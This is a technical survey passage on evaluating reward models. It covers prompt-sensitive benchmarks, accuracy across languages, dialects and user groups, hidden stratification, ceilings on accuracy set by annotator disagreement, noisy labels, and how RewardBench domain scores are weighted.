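For each case, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each answer was then given a tailored prompt. In one case about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer is paired with a request for a definition to use in legal documents, and a chatty one with a request to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each answer is the chosen one for its own prompt and a rejected one for the other three. Adding two paraphrases of every prompt brings the total to 13,164.

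Under this design, a reward model cannot succeed by judging general quality alone. For any two of the four answers, each should score higher than the other when paired with its own prompt. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always scored the same answer higher would be right once and wrong once, for a pairwise accuracy of 50%.

| Reward model | Chat (397 cases) | Writing (253) | Reasoning (225) | Safety (222) | Average |
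|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, ranking all four answers | 72.2% | 65.6% | 70.6% | 70.7% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judging each answer good or bad | 70.9% | 62.4% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 66.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 50.4% | 50.8% | 48.8% | 50.0% |

The top two averages differ by 0.2 points, but the general-purpose Qwen3 model leads by nearly five points in Reasoning. RM-Mistral-7B, which scored 96.9% on RewardBench's Chat domain, does no better than guessing in any of the four domains here.

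The mathematics and code in RMGAP's Reasoning domain were checked for correctness so that the answers would differ only in style. A low score there therefore doesn't mean that a reward model is bad at spotting wrong answers. The RMGAP paper suggests that derivations and code leave less room for stylistic differences, which would make the answers harder to tell apart.

The Safety domain has an even more misleading name. Its prompts are all harmless, and the makers removed any case in which a language model had refused to answer. A reward model with the same weakness as UltraRM-13b could score well here, because no pair tests whether the model prefers a refusal when it should. Someone who needs to know about harmful requests has to check the pairs rather than rely on the column heading.

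### Languages

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench* by machine-translating the RewardBench prompts and answers, having people check the translations, and removing prompts that were badly translated or too specific to English. It covers 23 languages with about 2,870 pairs each. Because every language has the same pairs, a difference in accuracy between languages can't come from one having harder questions.

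| Reward model | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.5% | 85.2% (French) | 81.9% (Persian) |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 79.8% (Spanish) | 64.0% (Hebrew) |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 70.5% | 75.5% (Portuguese) | 60.5% (Greek) |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | 68.1% | 73.6% (German) | 57.5% (Persian) |

URM beats BTRM by almost six points on average, but BTRM leads in Hebrew, 70.3% to 64.0%. A developer building a Hebrew assistant who chose by average score would pick the model that is less accurate in Hebrew.

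The effect of language also depends on the type of task. From English to the multilingual average, URM's accuracy fell by 20.8 points in Chat but only 3.4 in Safety, while Tülu 2's fell by 20.4 points in Chat and rose by one in Reasoning. Reporting scores only by language or only by task would hide these differences.

Some of the loss may come from awkward translation, since Gureja and colleagues found that reward models did better on better translations. The choice of languages also limits the results. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests models that judge answers about images, notes that none of the 23 languages counts as low-resource, meaning a language with little text available for training. It adds Bengali and Kazakh, of which only Kazakh counts as low-resource.

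### Dialects

Results can also differ among speakers of the same language. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They removed the programming examples from RewardBench, leaving 1,843 pairs, and rewrote each prompt and both of its answers using ten grammatical rules and ten rules for spelling that reflects pronunciation.

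All 17 models became less accurate, by four points on average and seven at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In the original English, the reward model scored the refusal higher than the answer that gave away the PIN, but in the rewritten version it scored the refusal lower.

Rules applied by a program don't produce quite the text that people write. Speakers of the dialect gave sentences with the pronunciation spellings 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The unnatural text could therefore explain part of the drop in accuracy.

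Another experiment in the same paper gives some reason to suspect this. Mire and colleagues compared the scores that reward models gave to matching texts in the two varieties. With the rewritten texts, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher on average. With 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, only six did, and nine scored African American Language significantly higher. However, the texts had no prompts, and reward models don't normally score text without one. The comparison also can't measure accuracy, because neither text in a pair is the better answer. Preference pairs written by speakers of the dialect would provide better evidence than either test.

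### Groups of users

Dividing by user group matters when people with different backgrounds ask different things. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, defined eight groups by academic field, from physics to quantitative finance. They took 2,000 papers from each field, turned each title into a request for an abstract, and used the real abstract as the answer. Eight reward models scored the abstracts. The researchers reasoned that a fair reward model should give every field the same average score, because experts had written all the abstracts.

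None did. In every model, at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of fields had significantly different averages.

These differences in average score don't measure pairwise accuracy, which depends only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a physics prompt would raise the physics average by 5 and leave the order of every pair unchanged. A reward model can therefore have very different averages for physicists and economists and still rank every pair correctly in both groups, and equal averages don't rule out poor accuracy for one group.

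Differences in average score between fields would matter if someone compared scores across prompts. For example, keeping only training answers that score above a fixed threshold could remove more answers from some fields than from others.

The paper also reports that the two reward models with the highest RewardBench ranks were the fairest. Its fairness measure divides the gap between the highest and lowest group averages by the mean score, which depends on an arbitrary zero point. If two groups average 1 and 3, the gap is 100% of the mean. Adding 10 to every score cuts the gap to 17% of the mean, although the model treats the groups no differently. The published values range from 9.8% to 262.9%, apart from one at −111.5%, and comparing them across models means little.

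Comparing raw scores is more informative when the content stays the same. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compares the scores that evaluators, including four reward models, give to parallel versions of the RewardBench pairs in 23 languages. Any difference in scores between languages must come from the language or the translation. Measuring accuracy by user group requires preference pairs labeled to reflect each group's own judgment.

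### Quality dimensions

An answer can be better because it is more correct, safer or more coherent, and a reward model may be good at detecting only some of these qualities. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark with about 1,000 test answers for each of six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

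For each dimension, MRMBench trains a small classifier instead of using preference pairs. It freezes the reward model and trains the classifier on the model's internal representation of an answer, which is the list of numbers from which the final layer computes the score. The classifier has to predict a label such as "harmful" or "harmless". If it succeeds, the representation contains information about that dimension.

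In the two-label version, the best reward model, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6%, scoring 90.9% on harmlessness and 69.9% on coherence. A baseline reward model, built on the chat model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct with open preference data, averaged 75.2%.

The test doesn't measure how the reward model uses the information. Its final layer could give signs of harm no weight, or even a positive one. MRMBench and RewardBench can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Eurus-RM-7B beats RM-Mistral-7B on MRMBench's harmlessness test, 82.2% to 67.3%, but loses on RewardBench's safety pairs, 81.2% to 87.1%.

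Some of the MRMBench figures also look odd. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which may mean that their classifiers gave nearly every answer the more common label. RM-Mistral-7B scored 79.3% on harmlessness with three labels and 67.3% with two, although the three-label task should be harder.

The benchmark is still useful for deciding where to look for weaknesses. A reward model is unlikely to judge a dimension well if a classifier can't recover that dimension from the model's representation. Confirming a weakness requires testing the model on pairs of answers that differ mainly in that dimension.

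### Subgroups that nobody has labeled

Evaluators can only divide a test set into groups they have thought of. Researchers in medical imaging use the term "hidden stratification" for the general problem in which a test set contains distinct groups of cases that its labels don't separate, and the overall result hides poor performance on some of them.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so it is similar to pairwise accuracy. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, the usual treatment. The AUC was 0.94 for X-rays with a drain and 0.77 for those without one.

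The model had apparently learned to identify collapsed lungs by looking for the drain used to treat them. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had been treated with a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients who were no longer in much danger. The model did worst on the untreated cases, in which a missed diagnosis can kill. A reward model that relies on length or formatting can have the same problem if most of its test pairs contain that cue.

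Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. One is to list subgroups in advance and label every test case. They did this for hip fractures, where the model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. For reward models, the list might include the language, the source of each answer, the difference in length between the answers and whether a refusal is correct. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking subsets in the test data itself, since later users can't divide a test by information that nobody recorded. A list includes only the subgroups its author thought of.

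Reading a model's errors can reveal other subgroups. A radiologist noticed the chest drain problem while looking through the model's mistakes. Similarly, someone reading Starling-RM-34B's errors on Chat Hard might notice that many of the answers it scored higher respond to a different question. This method takes less labeling, but a reader can easily miss a rare group or a pattern that isn't visible in the text.

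Clustering automates part of the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the X-rays by the model's internal representations and compared the groups with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed-lung cases in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group, a difference from which a human reviewer would quickly identify the cause. The method found almost nothing on a set of bone X-rays, where the high-error and low-error groups contained similar shares of the subgroups the researchers already knew to matter.

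*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason clustering can fail. During training, a network learns to discard details that don't help with its task, so the feature behind an error may be missing from its representation. Grouping reward model errors by outside information, such as answer length or another model's representation of the prompt, may avoid this problem.

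A developer can also generate failures instead of waiting for them to appear in a test set. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a language model trained to write good answers and steers its word choice toward fluent text that gets a low score from the reward model. If the answer is still good, the low score is an error. To search for bad answers with high scores, the method steers a model trained on reversed preferences toward high scores. The generated answers can reveal kinds of error that no existing pair contains, but they don't show how common those errors are in ordinary use.

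### The cost of smaller groups

Dividing a test set further leaves fewer pairs in each group, which makes each group's accuracy less certain. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models against individual users' preferences, has between 767 and 1,074 pairs in each domain, enough to estimate accuracy with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The smallest LLMBar subset in Chat Hard has 46 pairs, so its margin of error can reach 14 points.

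Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a reward model is equally good in 23 languages, and the test for each language has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging it as weak. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{23}$, or about 69%. Splitting each language into four task domains gives 92 groups and raises the chance to about 99%. Mire and colleagues used a stricter threshold for significance because they were testing 17 reward models at once, and the same precaution applies when testing many subgroups.

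Smaller groups are sometimes worth the loss of precision. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for finding groups of errors in image classifiers, favors small, uniform groups because a large one can mix several causes that need different remedies. But finer categories don't always add information. *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026) tested this on systems that look up documents before answering. Dividing questions more finely by complexity raised a measure of discriminative power from 0.007 to 0.053. For other ways of classifying the questions, using more than four categories brought little improvement.

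A sensible compromise is to fix a few divisions in advance, such as task type, direction of error and the languages that the product will support, and to treat anything found by searching as tentative until it is checked on new pairs. *HARVE* (2026), a method for repairing reward models, follows this rule. It uses only the training part of its data to find the three or four subcategories in which a reward model does worst, then measures the effect of the repair on pairs that were not used to choose them.

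## Estimating how much accuracy annotator disagreement allows

An accuracy of 75% can be close to the best possible in one domain and poor in another. A reward model can in principle get nearly every pair right if a program has checked which answer is correct. But when each label records one person's taste, no model can predict every label, because someone else might have chosen the other answer.

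Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, tested reward models on both kinds of pair from the PPE benchmark. The best model scored 68.3% on the crowdsourced preferences. Their own DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored about the same on the mathematics pairs, 68.8%, but it scored 97.5% when they also gave it the correct answer to each problem. The mathematics labels therefore allow an accuracy of at least 97.5%, far above 68.8%. The crowdsourced preferences have no correct answers to supply, so 68.3% may be near the limit for them.

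The agreement ceiling is the highest expected accuracy any model could reach on labels that annotators disagree about. Researchers have often used the rate at which two annotators agree to estimate it. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for instance, is that agreement between annotators is roughly the upper limit for a classifier. The agreement rate generally underestimates the ceiling, and a short calculation shows by how much.

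### From agreement to the ceiling

Suppose that each label is the vote of one annotator, picked at random from a large pool. For pair $i$, let $q_i$ be the share of the pool that prefers the more popular answer, so $q_i$ lies between 50% and 100%. The best a reward model can do is score the popular answer higher every time. It then matches the label whenever the annotator happens to hold the popular view, so the ceiling for the pair is $q_i$. Two independent annotators agree if both take the popular side or both take the other one:

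$$a_i = q_i^2 + (1-q_i)^2, \qquad c_i = q_i$$

If 80% of the pool prefers one answer, two annotators agree 68% of the time, but the ceiling is 80%. The ceiling minus the agreement rate is $(1-q_i)(2q_i-1)$, which is never negative, so the average ceiling $c$ is never below the average agreement $a$. The ceiling can't be lower because one annotator's vote can serve as a prediction of another's, and the agreement rate is the accuracy of that prediction.

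The agreement rate also sets an upper limit on the ceiling. Solving the first equation for $q_i$ gives $q_i = (1+\sqrt{2a_i-1})/2$. This curve flattens as agreement rises, so a mixture of clear and disputed pairs has a lower average ceiling than a set in which every pair is equally disputed. Together, the two limits are

$$a \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an agreement rate of 63% for Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data (HH-RLHF). That rate alone doesn't determine the accuracy ceiling, because very different test sets could produce it. If all annotators agree on 26% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, the ceiling is 63%. If 75.5% of annotators prefer the same answer on each pair, the ceiling is 75.5%.

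An agreement rate of 73% puts the ceiling on accuracy between 73% and 84%. If InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, its reward models, at 72.4%, could have been anywhere from 0.6 to nearly 12 points below the ceiling. A reader who mistook the agreement rate for the ceiling would conclude that the models had almost no room to improve.

The upper limit holds only if both annotators come from the same pool, but Anthropic's 63% is the rate at which researchers agreed with annotators. If the annotators agreed perfectly among themselves but used a different standard from the researchers, the highest achievable accuracy could be 100%, though the lower limit of 63% would still hold.

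### Majority votes and imprecise agreement rates

Some test sets ask several annotators about each pair and use the majority choice as the label. The best reward model picks the more popular answer, so it matches the label whenever that answer wins the vote. With three votes, the probability of a match is $q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of the annotator pool that prefers that answer. If 75.5% of the pool prefers one answer, that answer wins 85% of three-person votes and 90% of five-person votes. When the pool divides evenly, extra votes don't help, because the majority is as random as a single vote.

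| Agreement between two annotators | Ceiling, one vote | Ceiling, majority of three | Ceiling, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63–75.5% | 63–85% | 63–90% |
| 73% | 73–84% | 73–93% | 73–97% |
| 90% | 90–95% | 90–99% | 90–100% |

A reward model therefore could not sustain a score of 80% against single votes with 63% agreement, but that score could be ordinary against the majority of five votes. Test makers can also raise the highest achievable score by dropping pairs without a clear majority, though the score then describes only the clear cases.

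Many papers report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha or a similar statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common labels, alpha is approximately $2a-1$, where $a$ is the rate at which annotators agree, so an alpha of 0.25 means that annotators agree about 62.5% of the time, not 25%.

The agreement rate is an estimate. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, recommends reporting confidence intervals. If two people label 200 pairs and agree on 63% of them, the margin of error is almost seven points, which widens the possible range for the single-vote ceiling to about 56% to 81%.

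### Estimating the ceiling from repeated votes

Several votes on each pair give more information than an agreement rate. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) studied images instead of text, but the method applies equally to reward models. Two groups of five professional designers compared pictures from four image generators on nine criteria, such as color harmony and typography. Across 4,320 pairs, the designers were unanimous on 17.3%, split four to one on 36.1% and three to two on 46.6%.

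The researchers calculated two ceilings. For the first, they averaged the winning side's share of the votes:

$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.6 = 0.741$$

The second ceiling is 76.7%, the accuracy of a model that is right on every unanimous or four-to-one pair and guesses on the three-to-two pairs. A small preference model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, apparently 13 points below the first ceiling.

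Zhu and colleagues call the 74.1% a "leave-one-out" figure, meaning how accurately one designer predicts the majority vote of the other four. But their formula includes each designer's own vote in the majority. When the five designers split three to two on a pair, removing one of the three winning voters leaves a tie, and removing one of the two losing voters leaves a three-to-one majority for the other option. If a tie counts as half, a designer predicts the other four correctly 30% of the time on these pairs, instead of the 60% their formula gives. With this correction, the overall figure falls to about 60%, so the trained model is already roughly as good as a single designer.

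A model that matches one designer can still fall short of the ceiling, the highest accuracy that annotator disagreement allows. The vote counts imply that two designers agree on 57.6% of pairs. Based on that rate alone, the ceiling against majority labels could be anywhere from 58% to 83%. If the votes are independent, the shares of unanimous and divided votes narrow the range to about 70% to 81%. Both published ceilings fall within this range, so the trained model could still improve by at least nine points.

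Some of the room for improvement is on the pairs where annotators voted unanimously. The trained model was right on only 65.3% of them. Disagreement can't explain much of that error, so a reward model's accuracy on unanimous pairs is worth reporting separately.

Counting votes directly makes people look more predictable than they are, especially when there are few votes. If five designers flipped coins, either formula would give a ceiling of 69%, although nobody could predict their choices with better than 50% accuracy. If 80% of the pool prefers one answer, three random annotators will agree by chance 52% of the time, making it look as if nobody disagrees about that pair. Averaged over all possible votes, the direct estimate of the ceiling is 84% instead of 80%.

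Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tried to correct for this on texts that people had labeled by emotion, with an average of 3.4 annotators per text. With seven emotion categories, the direct method put the unavoidable error at 25.8%, while a statistical method designed for small samples put it at 39.1%. These estimates imply accuracy ceilings of 74% and 61%, respectively. The classifier under test had an accuracy of 61%, which is 13 points below the first ceiling and level with the second.

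Using the same votes to set the ceiling and score the model causes another problem, because chance variation in those votes affects both numbers. Inoshita divided each text's annotators into two groups, estimated the ceiling from one group and scored the classifier against the other. Inoshita also estimated how often each annotator answered at random. After these checks, the only conclusion Inoshita considered safe was that at least a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. For offensiveness and irony, which have two possible labels, as preference pairs do, the ceiling also depended heavily on the estimation method.

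Most preference datasets have fewer votes per pair than these two, so a single estimate of the accuracy ceiling deserves little trust when it is reported without a range or the number of people who labeled each pair.

### Scores above the ceiling

A score above the ceiling usually means that something is wrong with the ceiling or the test. Inoshita treats it as a warning that the ceiling estimate is too low, that test labels leaked into training, or that the ceiling and the score use different kinds of label, such as single votes and majority votes. On a small test, a score can also exceed the ceiling by chance. With 100 pairs and a true ceiling of 75%, a perfect predictor could easily score 80%.

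Lambert and colleagues wrote in 2024 that annotator disagreement limits accuracy to between 60% and 70% on preference sets like the four older ones in RewardBench. They gave those four sets half weight in the overall score, partly because of noise. Yet several reward models in their results averaged about 75% across the four sets, with RM-Mistral-7B the highest at 75.3%.

The most likely explanation is that the quoted range describes agreement and the true accuracy ceilings are higher. An agreement rate of 63% is compatible with an accuracy of 75%. Two of the four sets are also small or curated and may have cleaner labels. Some reward models that did well, such as UltraRM-13b, had also trained on other data from the same collections, so they could learn how those annotators tended to choose.

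A model can score above the usual rate of agreement between experts by learning the habits of particular annotators. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports this for models that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. A single team had labeled one of the datasets, so a model could learn to copy that team, and agreement between experts did not limit its accuracy. The better limit in such cases is self-agreement, which is how often an annotator makes the same choice when labeling the same item again. The 2016 Twitter study found that self-agreement was higher than agreement between annotators in every dataset but one.

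The older sets probably have lower ceilings than the rest of RewardBench. Liu and colleagues, who left these sets out of their overall score, had DeepSeek-GRM-27B judge each pair 32 times and combined the judgments that a second model rated best. This raised accuracy from 78.3% to 85.7% on Chat Hard but only from 66.7% to 69.4% on the older sets. A low ceiling would explain the smaller gain, although 69.4% is still well below RM-Mistral-7B's score.

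### Do the labels record real preferences?

The amount of annotator disagreement sets the accuracy ceiling whatever its cause, but the cause affects what a developer should do about it. If everyone prefers the same answer but some people click the wrong button, collecting more votes will recover the shared preference. If 60% of people want blunt feedback and 40% want gentle feedback, more votes will produce a stable label that is wrong for 40% of users. A reward model scored against single votes can then reach at most 60% accuracy, but one given each user's preference could reach 100%.

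Some annotators may have no settled preference. Wu tested this with an experiment on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked the participant to justify it. Four times per participant, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that called it the participant's choice.

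Participants objected in only 9% of the 200 switched cases. One participant had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" through the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

This is weaker evidence against the labels than it may seem, because Wu never asked participants to judge the same pair twice, so the experiment doesn't measure how often they would have repeated their first choice. Also, 40% of them showed some sign of awareness, so some may have noticed the switch and kept quiet. Participants' original choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is more direct evidence. Many of these pairs must be close calls, at least for people without special training.

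Using language models as annotators doesn't necessarily make the labels more stable. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when the prompt included an argument for the other answer and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model switched to that answer about 91% of the time.

In another experiment, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected labels in part of the training data and tested the resulting reward models on unchanged pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. With 30% swapped, the smaller of the two reward models was still more than 61% accurate. Random errors in a large training set partly cancel out, which is also why a reward model can predict labels better than the individual annotators it learned from.

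Wu emphasizes that the average gap between the chosen and rejected scores halved when 16% to 33% of the labels were wrong, depending on the model. A model that learns from less reliable labels should be less confident, so this result is less worrying than it sounds. A better sign of damage is that swapping 10% of the labels reversed the reward model's preference in 11% of the test pairs, while accuracy hardly changed. Swapping 30% of the labels did far more harm when Wu chose the closest pairs rather than the clearest. Unsettled preferences would probably cause errors on close pairs too, so an experiment with random swaps may underestimate the harm from those errors.

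Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether labels record preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- answers from people who have no opinion
- opinions that people form on the spot
- mistakes caused by the task, such as misreading it
- genuine preferences

One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and a rating of 0 to a differently worded one.

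Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same exchange clearly different ratings. They attributed 57% to the annotator having no opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. These figures cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that most labels reflect no real preference. The researchers expect preferences to be real when one answer is clearly better. They suggest looking for preferences that stay the same over time and under different wording, and that fit a person's related opinions and actual choices.

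Inconsistent annotators also differed from consistent ones in their judgments. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the new verdicts were not clearly better. Someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful will look very consistent, so removing inconsistent people could also remove a more permissive view.

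Consistency checks can't find every problem. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each can be perfectly consistent in their own judgments. In that case, clearer instructions would help more than extra votes.

Zhu and colleagues looked for groups with opposing tastes by counting cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random votes would produce a cycle for about 21% of prompts, while the designers produced cycles for 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. They concluded that there were no such groups, but the test can't support that, because if three designers shared one ranking and two shared the opposite, the majority would always follow the three and there would be no cycles. Comparing the same individuals' choices across many prompts would be a better way to find lasting differences.

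### Wrong labels

Wrong labels lower the ceiling even when there is a correct answer. If 5% of the labels in a code test are wrong, a reward model that judges every program correctly scores 95%. For a model with true accuracy $t$ and a share $e$ of labels reversed at random, the measured accuracy is

$$A = t(1-e) + (1-t)e$$

If 10% of the labels are reversed, a model that is really right 90% of the time scores 82%. A perfect score on such a test would suggest that the model had been trained on the labels.

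Measuring $e$ is difficult. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong. Cleanlab flagged 39% of Anthropic's data and 48% of SHP (a set of human preferences from Stanford), but only 3.6% of HelpSteer, in which people rated answers.

It is doubtful that close to half the labels in any of these sets are simply wrong. The sample count for Anthropic's data is exactly twice the number of training pairs that Wu reports, which suggests that the program evaluated each answer separately. A good answer can lose to a better one, and a poor answer can beat a worse one, so a program that evaluates each answer without its competitor may flag correct labels. Close calls and real differences in taste would further raise the number of flagged labels.

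Automatic checks can also miss systematic errors, because a model can learn a consistent mistake. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used training set labeled by a language model. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by reading examples, months after the release. If a test set were built from such ratings, the reward model that best reproduced the bug could score highest.

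Reading a random sample of pairs is a reasonable minimum for a new benchmark. The pairs that several strong reward models get wrong are also worth reading, though correcting the labels on only those pairs would favor the models used to find them.

### Comparing domains with different ceilings

Suppose a reward model scores 74% in chat and 78% in code, where the ceilings are 78% and 100% (invented figures). Code has the higher accuracy, but the model has much more left to gain there. A rescaled score shows how far the model has come from chance level $g$ towards the ceiling:

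$$s = \frac{A-g}{c-g}$$

| Domain | Accuracy | Ceiling | Calculation | Share of what is attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74% | 78% | 24 / 28 | 86% |
| Code | 78% | 100% | 28 / 50 | 56% |

Training on more chat preferences could add at most four points on this test, while judging code better could add 22. To show further progress in chat, a developer would have to collect more votes per pair or give the reward model information about the user.

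The rescaled score is only as accurate as the estimate of the ceiling. If the chat ceiling could lie anywhere between 75% and 84%, the model has achieved between 71% and 96% of what is attainable, and reporting 86% alone would be misleading. The ceiling must also be for the same kind of test as the accuracy score. With four answers per prompt, $g$ is 25% and the ceiling is the probability that the best possible model picks the labeled answer from all four.

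Rescaling works badly when the ceiling is close to chance. With a ceiling of 55%, an accuracy of 54% rescales to 80%, although the model does little better than guessing. On 400 pairs, the margin of error is about five points, as large as the gap between chance and the ceiling. Telling a good reward model from a useless one in such a domain requires better labels or many more pairs.

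## Averaging and weighting the domain scores

In the 2025 results for RewardBench 2, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher headline score than the trained reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B, 79.5% to 76.7%. The headline score gives every domain equal weight. If the same results were averaged with equal weight for every prompt, QRM would lead 83.0% to 80.4%.

### RewardBench 2: six equal domains

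Malik and colleagues score each domain separately and weight the six scores equally in the average. The domains contain between 102 and 495 prompts, so a prompt in the smallest domain affects the overall score nearly five times as much as one in the largest.

| Domain | Prompts | Share of prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 25.5% | 75.5 | 78.5 | −3.0 |
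| Precise instruction following | 160 | 8.6% | 61.9 | 37.2 | +24.7 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 9.8% | 89.8 | 70.0 | +19.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 24.1% | 88.1 | 95.8 | −7.7 |
| Focus | 495 | 26.5% | 80.5 | 95.4 | −14.9 |
| Ties | 102 | 5.5% | 81.1 | 83.2 | −2.1 |

The equal-domain averages are

$$\text{Gemini: } \frac{75.5+61.9+89.8+88.1+80.5+81.1}{6} = 79.5$$

$$\text{QRM: } \frac{78.5+37.2+70.0+95.8+95.4+83.2}{6} = 76.7$$

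For the per-prompt averages, each score is multiplied by its number of prompts, and the total is divided by 1,865:

$$\text{Gemini: } \frac{475(75.5)+160(61.9)+183(89.8)+450(88.1)+495(80.5)+102(81.1)}{1865} = 80.4$$

$$\text{QRM: } \frac{475(78.5)+160(37.2)+183(70.0)+450(95.8)+495(95.4)+102(83.2)}{1865} = 83.0$$

Gemini leads in only two domains, but by about 20 and 25 points. Those two domains carry a third of the weight in the equal-domain average and 18% in the per-prompt average. Weights halfway between the two schemes would give the models nearly identical overall scores.

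Neither scheme is clearly the natural choice. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, but the prompt counts don't show how often users ask each kind of question, because Malik and colleagues started with around 3,000 prompts and kept only those that passed their checks. Each of the 183 mathematics prompts, for instance, needed one correct and three incorrect answers, and the researchers verified every one by hand. Equal weights depend just as much on the researchers' decisions, because splitting Safety into two domains would nearly double its influence.

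The per-prompt average is statistically more precise. Precise instruction following and Ties contain only 14% of the prompts but contribute about two thirds of the sampling variance in Gemini's equal-domain average. Treating the Ties score as an ordinary accuracy, Gemini's margin of error is about 2.2 points with equal domains and 1.8 with equal prompts. If the two models' errors were independent, the margin on the difference between them would be roughly three points with equal domains and a little over two with equal prompts, so neither overall lead is very secure. The 25-point gap in precise instruction following is more secure, because its margin is about 11 points.

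### The Ties score

Ties is the one domain that doesn't use ordinary accuracy. Its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. The score combines two tests: whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

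Suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6, blue 4.2 and the wrong answer, brown, 3.0 (invented scores). The correct answers span 0.8 points and the lowest of them is 1.2 points above brown, so the model passes both tests. If brown scored 3.9, it would still pass the first test but fail the second, because the gap would be only 0.3. A policy trained on those scores would get more reward for switching from blue to red than from brown to blue.

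The Ties score also has a different chance level. In the other five domains, random scores pick the correct answer 25% of the time. On a Ties question with seven correct and seven incorrect answers, random scores would rank all the correct ones on top once in 3,432 attempts. The headline score averages the Ties score with the others as though they were on the same scale.

The weighting can change which language model looks like the better base for a reward model. Malik and colleagues trained many reward models on the same combined preference data. Averaged equally across domains, the best one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 73.3%, and the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8%. Qwen leads on Ties by 87.6% to 76.4%, but without that domain Llama leads by 72.1% to 70.4%. Llama also leads, by 78.7% to 75.5%, when Ties is included and every prompt counts equally. Qwen's half-point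 lead therefore depends on giving the 102 Ties questions, which have their own scoring rule, as much weight as each of the other domains.

### RewardBench: three rules in one score

The original RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, averages scores in several ways. Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, it uses per-prompt averages. According to the project's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *RewardBench* page, this keeps small subsets from getting too much weight. One of these subsets has only 28 pairs.

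Lambert and colleagues weight Reasoning differently. It contains 447 mathematics pairs and 984 code pairs, with 164 code pairs in each of six programming languages. They raise the weight of the mathematics pairs so that mathematics and code count equally, which makes one mathematics pair count as much as 2.2 code pairs.

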